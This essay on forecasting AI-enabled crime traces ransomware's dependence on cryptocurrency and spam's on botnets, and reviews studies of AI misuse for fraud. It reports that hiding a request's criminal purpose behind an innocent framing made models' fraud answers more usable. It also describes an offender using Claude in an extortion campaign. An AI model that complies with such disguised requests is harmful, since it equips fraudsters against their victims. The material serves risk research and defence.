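# Forecasting harms that come from AI combining with other technologies

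## How a harm can depend on more than one technology

Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an offender can sell back the key, became a large criminal business only after cryptocurrency let offenders collect ransoms at scale. Many harms follow this pattern, in which a tool does limited damage, sometimes for years, until a second technology, a service or a market makes it profitable. Such harms are hard to forecast because studying the tool more closely does not reveal the missing part, and there are too many possible combinations to check. Thirty technologies already make 435 pairs. AI complicates the problem because one model can write, translate, program and converse. It could be the missing part in many crimes, or it could make little difference to any of them because something else is still missing.

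A *capability* is what an AI model or other tool can do when tested by itself. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm or commit crime. A program that encrypts files quickly has the same capability whoever runs it, and most users are protecting their own data. A *complement* is another technology, service or market that a harm requires besides the tool itself. For ransomware, the complements include a way into the victim's computer and a way to get paid. The *bottleneck* is the part in shortest supply. Improving the other parts changes little until someone supplies it.

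A *payment channel* is the system through which victims' or customers' money reaches the offender. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes*, a paper in the journal Management Science, reports that cryptocurrency opened new payment channels and identifies ransomware as the dominant organised crime that uses them. *Cash-out* is the later step of turning stolen data, credit or cryptocurrency into money the offender can spend. An offender can have a working payment channel and still fail at cash-out, for instance if no exchange will convert their bitcoin.

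A *chokepoint* is a needed part supplied by so few firms that acting on them can disrupt the whole activity. A chokepoint need not be a bottleneck. For example, web addresses might be free and plentiful for fraudsters until the only company giving them away shuts down. *Uplift* is how much more an offender achieves with AI than with the tools already available, so a model that reproduces a scam script already circulating for free gives no uplift, even if the script is good. *Lag* is the time between the last needed part becoming available and the harm becoming common. If a tool exists for twenty years before its complement arrives, and the harm becomes common a year after that, the lag is one year.

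### A simple profit model

The following calculation is illustrative, with invented numbers that describe no actual crime. An offender's average profit per attempt is

profit = p × R × c − k

where p is the chance that the attack works, R the sum the offender demands, c the share of that sum the offender can collect, and k the cost of an attempt.

| Case | p | R | c | k | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
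| Starting point | 1% | $1,000 | 2% | $1.00 | −$0.80 |
| The attack works twice as often | 2% | $1,000 | 2% | $1.00 | −$0.60 |
| Payment becomes easy | 1% | $1,000 | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Attempts become cheap | 1% | $1,000 | 2% | $0.10 | $0.10 |

At the starting point, an attempt costs a dollar and brings in 20 cents. A better attack tool might roughly double the success rate, but the attempt would then bring in only 40 cents. If c stayed at 2%, the success rate would have to reach 5% for the crime to break even. Raising c to 60% makes the same mediocre attack profitable.

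The value of the better tool also depends on when it arrives. Doubling p is worth 20 cents an attempt when c is 2% and $6 when c is 60%, even though the tool is the same. A forecaster who saw the tool do no harm when c was 2% has therefore learned little about what it will do when c is 60%. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) treats production inputs as multiplying in the same way, so that a good worker at one task is worth more when the workers at the other tasks are good too.

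In the last row, payment is as difficult as it was at the start and the attack works no more often, but the crime is now profitable because each attempt costs a tenth as much. If AI does the writing and talking that people used to do, cheap AI labour can be the missing part. Cheaper labour matters most where margins are thin. Once c is 60%, the same cut in k raises profit only from $5.00 to $5.90. And at ten cents an attempt, someone can make a living only by making a very large number of attempts, which brings in new constraints such as the supply of victims, accounts and web addresses.

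The formula covers a single attempt and leaves out how a crime starts, grows and stops growing. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) supplies a framework for this by comparing a cybercrime to a start-up company. The framework covers what infrastructure lets the crime begin, what barriers to entry its founders face, how it can scale, what inhibits scaling, why defenders may be ineffective, and what finally limits growth. A post introducing the paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper points out that, unlike an ordinary start-up, a malware gang cannot raise venture capital. A legitimate company can lose 60 cents on every customer for years while investors wait for the missing part to become available. A gang has to fund itself from its takings, so what it does depends much more on whether it is profitable today.

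### What a capability evaluation measures

AI developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities before and after release. A capability evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. In cybersecurity, the tasks are often "capture the flag" puzzles, adapted from human competitions, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

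The UK's AI Security Institute applied this method to fraud. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts to write scripts for romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each script had twelve prompts, two for each of six stages of the crime. Some scripts stated the criminal purpose openly, while others hid it behind an innocent one, such as preparing a security presentation. The researchers ran 20,088 tests on fourteen models, and another AI model graded every response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured how ready the response was for use, and "information access" measured how far it went beyond what experts judged a web search would give.

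For actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or generic information. For information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Safeguards accounted for much of this. Across all models, 5.6% of responses contained material a fraudster could use immediately, compared with 22.5% among models whose safety training had been removed. Hiding the purpose of a request also raised actionability scores, by an average of 0.86 points.

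The second scale is a rough attempt to measure uplift, because its baseline is expert opinion rather than the performance of people using a search engine. The study also covers only text, while much reported AI fraud involves images and video, and its models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones. Even with the newest models, the study would lack a separate stage for cash-out, since its six stages are planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. In the profit formula, the scores bear on p and k and hardly at all on c, so the crime might still lose money even if a model scored 6 on every prompt.

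*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes the general argument that testing an AI capability covers only part of a risk assessment. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, but the test score provides only part of what is needed to estimate how often it will occur. How often offenders use a capability also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims at once, requires little skill, and gets past existing defences.

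Their main example is phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models seemed to meet all four conditions, and researchers had shown that the models wrote effective phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domain names. If the loss of free domains cut phishing sharply while access to language models did not visibly increase it, writing emails was probably not the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures, which stop in 2024 and so cannot rule out a later rise.

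The phishing tests may have had another flaw. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If Herley is right, a test that rewards fluent, convincing emails measures a quality many scammers do not want.

An evaluation can show that a model can supply one part of a harm. It can't show on its own which other parts offenders will combine it with, when the last of those parts will arrive, or how far the activity will spread before defenders or competitors limit it, because that information lies outside the model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017. It began with a single leaked hacking capability, but its effects depended on North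 Korea's strategic aims, on how Britain's National Health Service had arranged its computers, and on "the maturation of Bitcoin". Testing the leaked tool would have revealed none of these, which is why Gekker and colleagues call for "implications analysis", which means tracing the paths from capabilities to effects on society.

### Two views of what to watch

People who accept all of this still disagree about where a forecaster should look first.

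On one view, AI capability is the best early signal because AI removes many bottlenecks at once. Earlier criminal tools mostly did one job each. A capable general model can write the first message, translate it, keep up the conversation for weeks, fix the code and produce the paperwork, so one improvement in the model both raises p and lowers k. It may also raise c, if forged identity documents help criminals open the accounts that receive the money. On this view, the phishing figures show only that early models removed a single bottleneck, and a model that removes most of the bottlenecks will have a different effect.

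Economic theory gives this some support. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model firms whose work is a sequence of dependent steps. They find that the gains from automation depend on both how many steps suit AI and how those steps cluster in the workflow, because AI can carry out a whole chain of neighbouring steps. A firm can even benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, if the step is in the middle of such a chain. The paper covers lawful work, but a fraud is also a sequence of steps. If the same logic applies to fraud, better AI might have little effect for some time and then a large effect once it can do the last missing step in a chain.

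Gekker and colleagues describe AI tools emerging across the whole course of an attack, from finding vulnerabilities to moving between machines inside a network. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release for an international scientific review, reports that in 2025 an AI agent outperformed at least 95% of the teams in a large hacking contest, and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Capability is also easier to track than criminal markets, because testers can measure it on the day a model comes out, whereas the markets are only partly visible, and usually only after a delay.

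The opposing view is that business models and infrastructure decide what offenders do. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) make the fullest case for it in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They argue that a lack of technical skill rarely holds a cybercrime business back, since most offenders already rely on old scripts and rented services. The hard part is the dull work of administration, managing customers and cashing out while police and platforms try to interfere. Laboratory demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to adoption. Hughes and colleagues compare them to Rowhammer, a highly complex attack that is largely absent from real cybercrime.

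Hughes and colleagues' findings from the forums fit the thin-margin case in the profit model. Offenders were using AI mainly in schemes that already depended on automation and earned very little per attempt, such as websites stuffed with text to attract advertising money, social media bots and some romance fraud. Low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts. The researchers found no market for AI services that would run servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or handle cash-out. They describe the opposite outcome, a "Stand-Alone Complex" in which individuals buy a crime gang in a box and let it run, only as a hypothetical.

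*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum. The researchers sorted nine of its communities into six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to "extraction", their name for laundering and cash-out. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 were in the tools stage, 5 in extraction and 3 in execution, the stage where offenders act against banks. The tools community's much larger size does not explain the gap, because AI came up in 1.04% of its content and 0.04% of extraction's. Extraction posts drew more replies than those of any other stage, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of laundering. Offenders therefore seem to need the most help with laundering and cash-out, where they rarely discuss AI.

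Discussion of AI surged in the tools community after ChatGPT's release, then reached execution after 18 months and extraction after 27. A defender of the capability view could read this as AI use spreading down the chain, with the early surge as a warning. The last two stages have only 8 mentions between them, which is too few to settle the question. Forum discussion is also an imperfect measure of use. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their sources offer little insight into deepfake fraud against companies, which more professional groups appear to commit. Both studies also largely describe behaviour up to about the end of 2025, before the more capable agents of 2026.

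The dispute extends beyond fraud to biological weapons. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the same international review finds that AI can supply laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting. It also finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because there are practical barriers to making a weapon.

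The two views imply different timing. If capability is the better predictor, a harm should grow soon after the tool becomes good enough, with offenders finding or improvising whatever else they need. If infrastructure matters more, the harm should grow only once a payment channel, supplier or market exists, even if the tool is old and has not improved. Cheap AI labour makes the distinction less clear, since it is a capability that directly affects the business model. Past cases can help test the two views if records show when each part became available, when the harm began to grow quickly, and which part forecasters at the time thought was missing.

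## Ransomware and cryptocurrency

Criminals were demanding ransoms for locked files almost twenty years before Bitcoin existed. That gap is long enough to show what ransomware and its later payment channel could each do without the other.

### Ransom demands before Bitcoin

In December 1989, a program now called the AIDS trojan began locking people's computers. It came on a floppy disk that offered information about the user's risk of contracting AIDS. The program did no damage for the first 90 restarts, then encrypted files and accused the user of breaking a licence agreement. Hampton and Baig's *Ransomware* (2015), a survey of 29 strains, gives the ransom as $189. The victim had to post a cheque to Panama and wait for a disk that would undo the damage.

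The payment method and the encryption in this scheme were both weak. A cheque takes days to arrive, a bank has to honour it, and a postal address gives police somewhere to look. The program also contained the key, so anyone who took the code apart could recover the files without paying.

For the next fifteen years, malware authors rarely attempted extortion. Many in the 1990s were hobbyists showing off. Those who turned professional in the early 2000s stole passwords, earned advertising money or rented out hijacked computers. These businesses worked best when victims didn't notice the malware, whereas extortion required telling them about it. Hampton and Baig add that extortion involved too many points of contact. A payment company had to process the money, and the offender had to hear from the victim, confirm the payment and send back a key.

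Ransomware's encryption improved before offenders began demanding Bitcoin. Early versions of GPCode, a ransomware family that appeared in December 2004, used weak keys or deleted the original files in ways that let victims restore them, but its developers kept fixing it. Hampton and Baig write that strong cryptography reached ransomware only in 2013. However, their own feature-by-feature table lists a GPCode version from November 2010 as having a sound cipher, keys and key management. If the table is right, offenders had reliable encryption about three years before they began demanding ransoms in Bitcoin.

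Collecting the money was still awkward. Kshetri (2017) explains in *Cryptocurrencies May Be a Dream Come True for Cyber-Extortionists* that extortionists used to ask for Western Union transfers or bank deposits, which investigators could easily trace. Some offenders moved to prepaid vouchers, which a victim could buy for cash in a shop and pass on as a code. Vouchers concealed the offender better, but the companies that issued them could keep records or refuse to redeem them. Shops also sold them only in amounts up to a few hundred dollars.

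Vouchers were enough for small ransoms. Reveton, a 2012 program that locked the screen without encrypting anything, relied on them. Hampton and Baig say extortion took off as a way to make money around 2012, a year before any ransomware strain in their survey accepted bitcoin.

CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, appears to have been the first ransomware strain to combine strong encryption with cryptocurrency. The original version also accepted an older payment service, so it did not depend on cryptocurrency until version 2.0 dropped that service in December. Ransomware reportedly grew by 500% in 2013.

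Hampton and Baig argue that three technologies had to be combined before ransomware could succeed: strong encryption, anonymous communication and untraceable payment. They credit CTB-Locker with combining them first, using the anonymity network Tor for communication. But their table dates CTB-Locker to July 2014, after the growth they attribute to it, so anonymous communication was probably not the last technology needed. Later evidence also suggests this. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, analysed ransomware reports filed by banks and other firms since 2022. Among reports that recorded how offenders contacted victims, 67% mentioned Tor and 28% mentioned email.

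| Part | First available | Good enough for a large criminal business |
|---|---|---|
| A lock the victim cannot open | Shown in a working prototype in 1996 | 2010 (GPCode) or 2013 (CryptoLocker) |
| Contact with the victim | 1989, by post | Email often suffices; Tor use spread from 2014 |
| Small payments from individuals | 1989, by cheque | About 2012, with prepaid vouchers |
| Large payments from organisations | 2009, with Bitcoin | Mid-2010s, once firms could readily buy bitcoin |
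| Gangs organised to attack companies | Isolated cases earlier | Late 2010s |

### Two early forecasts

Cryptographers described both the payment channel and the lock in the 1990s, in separate papers.

Von Solms and Naccache (1992), in *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes*, examined a form of digital cash that the cryptographer David Chaum had invented to protect people's privacy. In Chaum's system a bank signs a digital coin without seeing it. The customer picks a random number x, which identifies the coin, and a second random number r, which disguises it. The customer then sends the bank

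r³ × f(x)

where f is a public function that nobody can run backwards. The bank takes one unit of money from the customer's account and returns the cube root of what it received, r × ∛f(x). The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which only the bank can take cube roots, so the root serves as its signature. The customer divides by r and keeps ∛f(x). Any shop can cube this number to check that the coin is genuine. When the coin returns to the bank, the bank recognises its own signature but cannot tell whose withdrawal produced the coin.

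Von Solms and Naccache considered how blind signatures could have changed a real crime from 1970s Tokyo. A man opened a bank account under the name Kobayashi, kidnapped an actor's baby and demanded that five million yen be paid into the account. Police had the bank's central computer trace cash withdrawals as they happened, stationed officers near every cash machine, and arrested him within days. With blind signatures, he could have made the bank sign disguised coins and publish the results in a newspaper. Only he could have turned the published numbers into money, and he would not have needed to go near a cash machine.

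This forecast correctly identified collecting payment as the bottleneck, since that was where Kobayashi's scheme failed. Other cryptographers took the forecast seriously. In *Fair Blind Signatures* (1995), Stadler, Piveteau and Camenisch cited ransom and money laundering as reasons to design digital cash that a trusted party could trace when necessary.

Offenders eventually adopted Bitcoin, which differs from Chaum's cash in two ways. Chaum's cash needed a bank, which could have built in such a tracing mechanism, whereas Bitcoin has no issuer to do so. Bitcoin is also much less private, because it records every payment in a public ledger, which analysts now use to estimate ransom totals. Von Solms and Naccache thought a perfect crime required untraceable money, but ransomware became a large business using money that investigators can often trace. Traceable money is enough for offenders as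 long as the payment is hard to reverse and the recipient is out of reach. Von Solms and Naccache also did not imagine that software could hold data for ransom, so the offender in their scenario still had to kidnap a child.

Young and Yung (1996) supplied the software in *Cryptovirology*. They asked whether a computer virus could make its host depend on it, like a parasite that kills its host if removed. Earlier attempts had failed, as the AIDS trojan had, because a victim can always stop a virus, study it and find any secret it contains.

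Young and Yung prove that this problem is unavoidable if computing power is unlimited, because the victim can read the same program as the virus's author and so can repair anything the author can. Real victims have limited computing power, and public-key cryptography relies on that limit. It uses one key to lock files and another to unlock them, and nobody can feasibly work out the unlocking key from the locking key. The virus carries only the locking key, while its author keeps the other. A victim who takes the program apart can learn exactly how it locked the files and still be unable to open them. The victim can, however, restore the files from a backup made before the attack.

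### Reading the 1996 paper against its reputation

The paper now has a reputation for predicting ransomware. It deserves this for its account of encryption, but its account of ransom payments is quite different from what happened.

In the basic attack, the virus displays its author's phone number. The victim calls, and the author asks for "a suitable ransom". Young and Yung do not specify how the victim would pay. They suggest that the two sides could use a public bulletin board to exchange messages without exposing the author, but they offer no equivalent way to send money. An extortionist who followed the paper in 1996 would have had the same problem collecting the money as the author of the AIDS trojan.

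A longer passage deals with ransoms paid in information. The attacker demands a particular file from the victim in exchange for the key, and the paper explains how to check that the file is genuine. Electronic money appears at the end of the passage, mainly as a target. A virus could search a computer for electronic banknotes, encrypt them, and hold them all until the owner handed over half. This attack would work only on people who already kept electronic money on their computers, whereas victims of modern ransomware who own no cryptocurrency buy some to recover something else.

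Young and Yung cite von Solms and Naccache in the same passage. They knew about both unbreakable encryption and ransom paid in anonymous digital cash, but offenders did not widely adopt their way of combining the two.

The paper's main recommendation was to control and audit access to cryptographic tools, which it called "perhaps the major issue". It warned that building strong cryptography into operating systems might reduce security, because virus writers could use it without understanding it. Industry instead built strong encryption into almost every computer and phone, where it protects far more data than criminals use it to lock up. The paper's own experiment also gives a reason to doubt the recommendation, because the prototype carried all its own cryptographic code and was still tiny. Restricting the tools on a victim's machine would therefore have inconvenienced a competent offender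 but not stopped them. The paper did not propose any way to make ransoms harder to collect.

Two decades later, Young and Yung (2017) revisited their prediction in another article titled *Cryptovirology*. They wrote that their 1996 conference paper had proposed extorting electronic money, that this now happens with bitcoin, and that they had described the "exact 'business model'" of an industry worth an estimated $1 billion a year. The claim about extorting electronic money is true in a narrow sense, since the owner of the captured banknotes would surrender half of them. The claim about the business model goes too far, because the 1996 paper describes locking the data, making a demand and returning the key, but no general way for victims to pay, no choice of victims by what they could afford, and no division of labour between criminals.

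The 2017 article also says that the earlier work recommended a diligent backup strategy. The 1996 paper mentions frequent backups as a defence in one sentence near the end of its countermeasures, but gives much more prominence to controlling cryptography.

Young and Yung recall that some people in their audiences thought the attack was pointless because an offender would gain no more from it than from deleting the hard drive. Others insisted that no victim would ever pay. For about sixteen years the sceptics seemed to be right. Someone judging the forecast in 2005 would have found that the mechanism was sound but that very few criminals used it, and could easily have concluded that it did not matter.

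### How much cryptocurrency caused

Kshetri argues that ransomware is mainly a payment problem. He says that obtaining the proceeds is often the biggest challenge cybercriminals face, so a fast channel that conceals the recipient removes their main obstacle. The long quiet period after 1996 is consistent with this view. Reveton's growth supports it only in part, because it shows that payment mattered but that criminals could collect it through vouchers instead of cryptocurrency.

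WannaCry shows that ransomware can earn little even with a working payment channel. In May 2017 it locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries and demanded between $300 and $600 in bitcoin for each. Its operators received about $241,000, or roughly $1.20 per computer. According to Kshetri, 0.4% of victims paid. The operators had to match payments to victims by hand, and a flaw in the software made it almost impossible to decrypt a paying victim's files. A month later Nayana, a South Korean web hosting company that urgently needed its data back, paid a different group more than $1 million in bitcoin after an attack on about 150 of its servers. That was more than four times what all of WannaCry's victims paid through the same channel.

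In *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Lyne and MacColl (2026) date the modern ransomware business to the late 2010s. They say that novel technical capabilities did not drive it, since many elements of the attacks had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. They list six factors instead, including cryptocurrency. The other five are the shift from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, attacks that people run by hand and tailor to each victim, specialisation among criminals, gangs structured like businesses, and brands that victims recognise, which help gangs negotiate.

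Lyne and MacColl also argue that criminals innovate when an existing source of income closes, and rarely because a new technology has appeared. In Hampton and Baig's chronology, for example, fraudsters made money until 2011 by frightening people into buying fake antivirus software. A crackdown on their card payment processing then ended most of this fraud almost overnight, and ransom demands took off the following year. The order of events supports Lyne and MacColl, although it does not prove that the same people switched from one crime to the other. It also supports Kshetri, because the fraudsters had lost a payment channel.

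The six factors are hard to rank because they multiply, like the terms of the profit formula. Suppose a gang stops attacking households for $300 and starts attacking companies for $300,000. With bitcoin, it may collect most of that. If it had to use vouchers worth a few hundred dollars each, it would need about a thousand of them, so it could collect almost nothing and the switch would be pointless. WannaCry used bitcoin but lacked most of the other factors, and it earned very little. The evidence suggests that without cryptocurrency, offenders could extort small sums from individuals but could hardly have extorted large sums from organisations on today's scale. There is no good way to say how much of the total income to credit to cryptocurrency, because removing any one of several necessary factors would remove most of it.

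The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Bitcoin began operating in January 2009, and CryptoLocker arrived about four years later, in 2013. In 2009, however, Bitcoin had very few users and no established exchange where a victim could buy it. Online drug markets were using it by 2011, and counting from then gives a lag of two years. For ransoms from companies, the relevant date is later still. Kshetri cites a mid-2016 survey in which a third of British firms had already bought bitcoin in case they needed to pay an attacker. Attackers turned to organisations at around that time, so the lag for this larger form of the crime may have been close to zero. A forecaster who counted from Bitcoin's launch would have expected the harm too early, and might have given up on the forecast before victims could easily pay.

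### What victims have paid

Reported ransomware payments rose long after all the technical components were available. *FinCEN data shows $4.5B in ransomware payments, record spike in 2023* (Paganini, 2025) gives the American totals. Firms reported about $2.4 billion in payments for the nine years from 2013 to 2021, and $1.1 billion for 2023 alone. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting, but the 2023 peak came a decade after CryptoLocker.

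In 2024 the reported total fell by a third, to $734 million, while the number of incidents fell only slightly, from 1,512 to 1,476. FinCEN attributes the decline to police action against two gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN*. Cryptocurrency was as easy to use as before, so if FinCEN is right, the organisation of the gangs had a large effect on their income, as Lyne and MacColl's account would predict.

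The most recent worldwide total, from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, is $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, down 8% from $892 million in 2024 (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). The decline may disappear as the company identifies more payments. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. Even so, payments in 2025 were lower than in 2020 and 2021 (*Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, Infosecurity Magazine).

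Over the same year, the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50%, while the share of victims paying fell to 28%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier figures for that share as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. The drop to 28% may be overstated, because gangs sometimes repost old victims or claim victims of other gangs, which inflates the number of attacks and makes payment look rarer than it is. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

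Figures for 2026 so far cover attacks and individual cases. A comparable yearly total will not be available until the year ends. The security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks from January to June, about 6% more than a year earlier, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Connolly (2026) reports in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* that activity reached new highs between July and September.

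*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) covers the incidents that Coveware, a negotiation firm, handled in the same three months. Nearly 80% ended without a payment. The median payment was $400,000 and the average was just over $1 million. Coveware's clients are not a representative sample of victims, which may be why its median is much higher than Chainalysis's, but both companies find that most victims now refuse to pay.

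Coveware also describes gangs that have stopped encrypting anything. They steal data, often by deceiving an employee over the phone, and demand money not to publish it. These gangs no longer need the encryption method that Young and Yung designed, but they still need a way to collect large payments remotely.

### What AI has changed so far

In late August 2025, Anthropic reported that an offender had used its AI model Claude to steal data from dozens of victims in an extortion campaign, according to the news site Mugglehead. The case shows that criminals have used a general-purpose model in real extortion, not just in demonstrations. The campaign was small compared with the 4,381 attacks that Bitdefender counted in the first half of that year.

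*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, had already made a much larger claim, that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products. The number comes from a list of 2,811 attacks, of which the paper links 2,272 (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups.

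That count of 2,272 is exactly the sum of the attacks the paper lists for the eight groups it names as users of AI. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted every attack by those groups, including all 815 by LockBit, with no evidence about whether each attack used AI. The evidence that the groups used AI is also thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose headline says the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. The paper also describes WannaCry, from 2017, as an AI-powered attack.

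TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the paper and that MIT Sloan withdrew it in November 2025. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, MIT said a revised version was in preparation. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) calls the 80% claim hyperbolic. In the 163 cybercrime forum conversations it studied, from January to July 2025, participants expressed curiosity about AI but also doubts about whether it worked and whether criminals could use it safely.

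Beaumont's main evidence, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, was that firms investigating real incidents keep finding that attackers get in the same ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. This is good evidence about how attacks begin, but weaker evidence about whether gangs use AI afterwards, when they sort through stolen files or negotiate.

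A prototype caused similar confusion in 2025, when the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a research project at New York University. A complete run cost about 70 cents in AI services, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. That is very little money for such a capability, but gangs already had enough ransomware.

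Ransomware gangs also have plenty of ways into companies. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the entry to other criminals. Chainalysis cites figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ showing that the average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of AI-assisted tools. In 2025, brokers received about $14 million and ransomware gangs received $820 million. The price of access fell by roughly 70% and ransom income did not grow, as one would expect if access was not what limited the gangs. Lyne and MacColl make the same point about AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. When the gang Cl0p used a single flaw to take data from more than a thousand victims at once, it showed signs of struggling to manage them all.

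Lyne and MacColl find mostly mundane uses of AI. Leaked chats from the BlackBasta gang show members discussing ChatGPT for writing phishing emails, fixing code and checking stolen email addresses. Even in JADEPUFFER, a recent operation that used AI agents, a person chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw each stage.

They expect AI to matter more after the theft. Gangs copy whole databases and often lack the time, expertise or English to discover what they have taken. A language model can supply that scarce labour by reading the data for them. FulcrumSec, a group that makes its money mainly from data theft, used one to look for leverage in stolen files and used the results in its negotiations. In March 2026 criminals opened Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for data from earlier ransomware attacks, so cheap analysis could make data from old thefts valuable again.

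AI's effect on ransomware gangs' income is still uncertain. FulcrumSec entered Coveware's ranking of the most active groups in the third quarter of 2026, with 4% of cases, but Coveware does not connect its rise to AI. Payment rates remained near their historic lows. AI can help a gang find the most damaging document in a stolen database, but the victim still has no proof that the gang will delete it. When British police disrupted LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data from victims who had paid. The Silent Ransom Group's chats, leaked publicly in 2026, exposed several companies that had paid to keep their incidents secret. A decryption key is different because the victim can test it. Coveware expects that some gangs may therefore return to simpler attacks with more predictable results.

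## Spam and networks of hijacked computers

Spammers in the 2000s faced a different obstacle from early ransomware offenders. They could already collect payment, because they sold pills, replica watches and pirated software to willing customers who paid by card. But mail providers kept blocking the machines that sent their advertisements. Spammers got around this with *botnets*, networks of computers that an offender has infected with malware and controls remotely.

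### From mail servers to botnets

Email advertising can be profitable at response rates too low for other kinds of advertising. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of mailing a thousand paper advertisements at $250 to $1,000, with a response rate of about 2%. Spammers for hire charged about eight cents per thousand emails. At that price it pays to send as many as possible, but a machine that sends millions of messages is easy to notice and block.

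Clayton's 2004 seminar slides, *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, list how spammers responded. They moved from disposable dial-up accounts to open relays, which were mail servers that forwarded messages for anyone. They then used open proxies, badly configured computers that passed on other people's traffic and so hid its source, and later took over machines completely with malware. According to Kanich and colleagues, shared blocklists, which mail servers consult to reject mail from known spam addresses, drove spammers to build large botnets.

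Spammers were switching to hijacked computers by early 2004, although accounts from the time disagree about how far the switch had gone. In February, *Save the Mails* (Gillmor, 2004) cited an estimate that two-thirds of spam came from machines compromised by viruses and worms. In May, Laurie and Clayton (2004) still thought spam was more likely to be sent through open proxies, and described hijacking as a recent development in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They cited estimates that the MyDoom virus had infected between half a million and a million computers that January.

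A hijacked home computer starts out with no record of sending spam, but it doesn't stay unknown for long. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 hijacked machines against a major blocklist in 2008 and found that 81% appeared on it at some point. Of the machines listed only after they had received orders to send spam, half were listed within an hour and a half. Botnets had the advantage of cheap replacements. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) cites prices of about $200 per thousand infected computers in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia.

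Botnet owners gained a regular income by renting their networks to spammers under contract. The spam could also infect more computers and so enlarge the networks.

Spam was already common when botnets arrived, so this case has no clear lag to measure between the new technology and the harm, unlike the case of Bitcoin and ransomware. Spam made up 56% of all email in November 2003, according to figures that Laurie and Clayton cite. Botnets let the spam business survive and grow after blocking had made older methods unreliable. Estimates of daily volume rose from 47 billion messages in June 2004 to more than 120 billion in 2008, though the two figures come from different companies.

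### The chain behind one sale

Levchenko and colleagues traced the suppliers behind a single advertisement for Viagra. On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an email containing a picture of pills and their prices. Clicking the picture led to a web address registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A computer in China directed the browser to one in Brazil, which supplied the pages of a shop called Pharmacy Express.

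The shop was one brand of a Russian *affiliate programme*, a business that runs online shops and pays independent advertisers, called affiliates, a commission on the sales they bring in. Commissions were typically 30% to 50%. The programme provided the shop's design, the payment service and the goods, so the affiliate only had to attract customers.

At the checkout, a computer in Turkey collected the customer's card details. The customer's bank then sent the money through Visa to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan that accepted card payments on the seller's behalf. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

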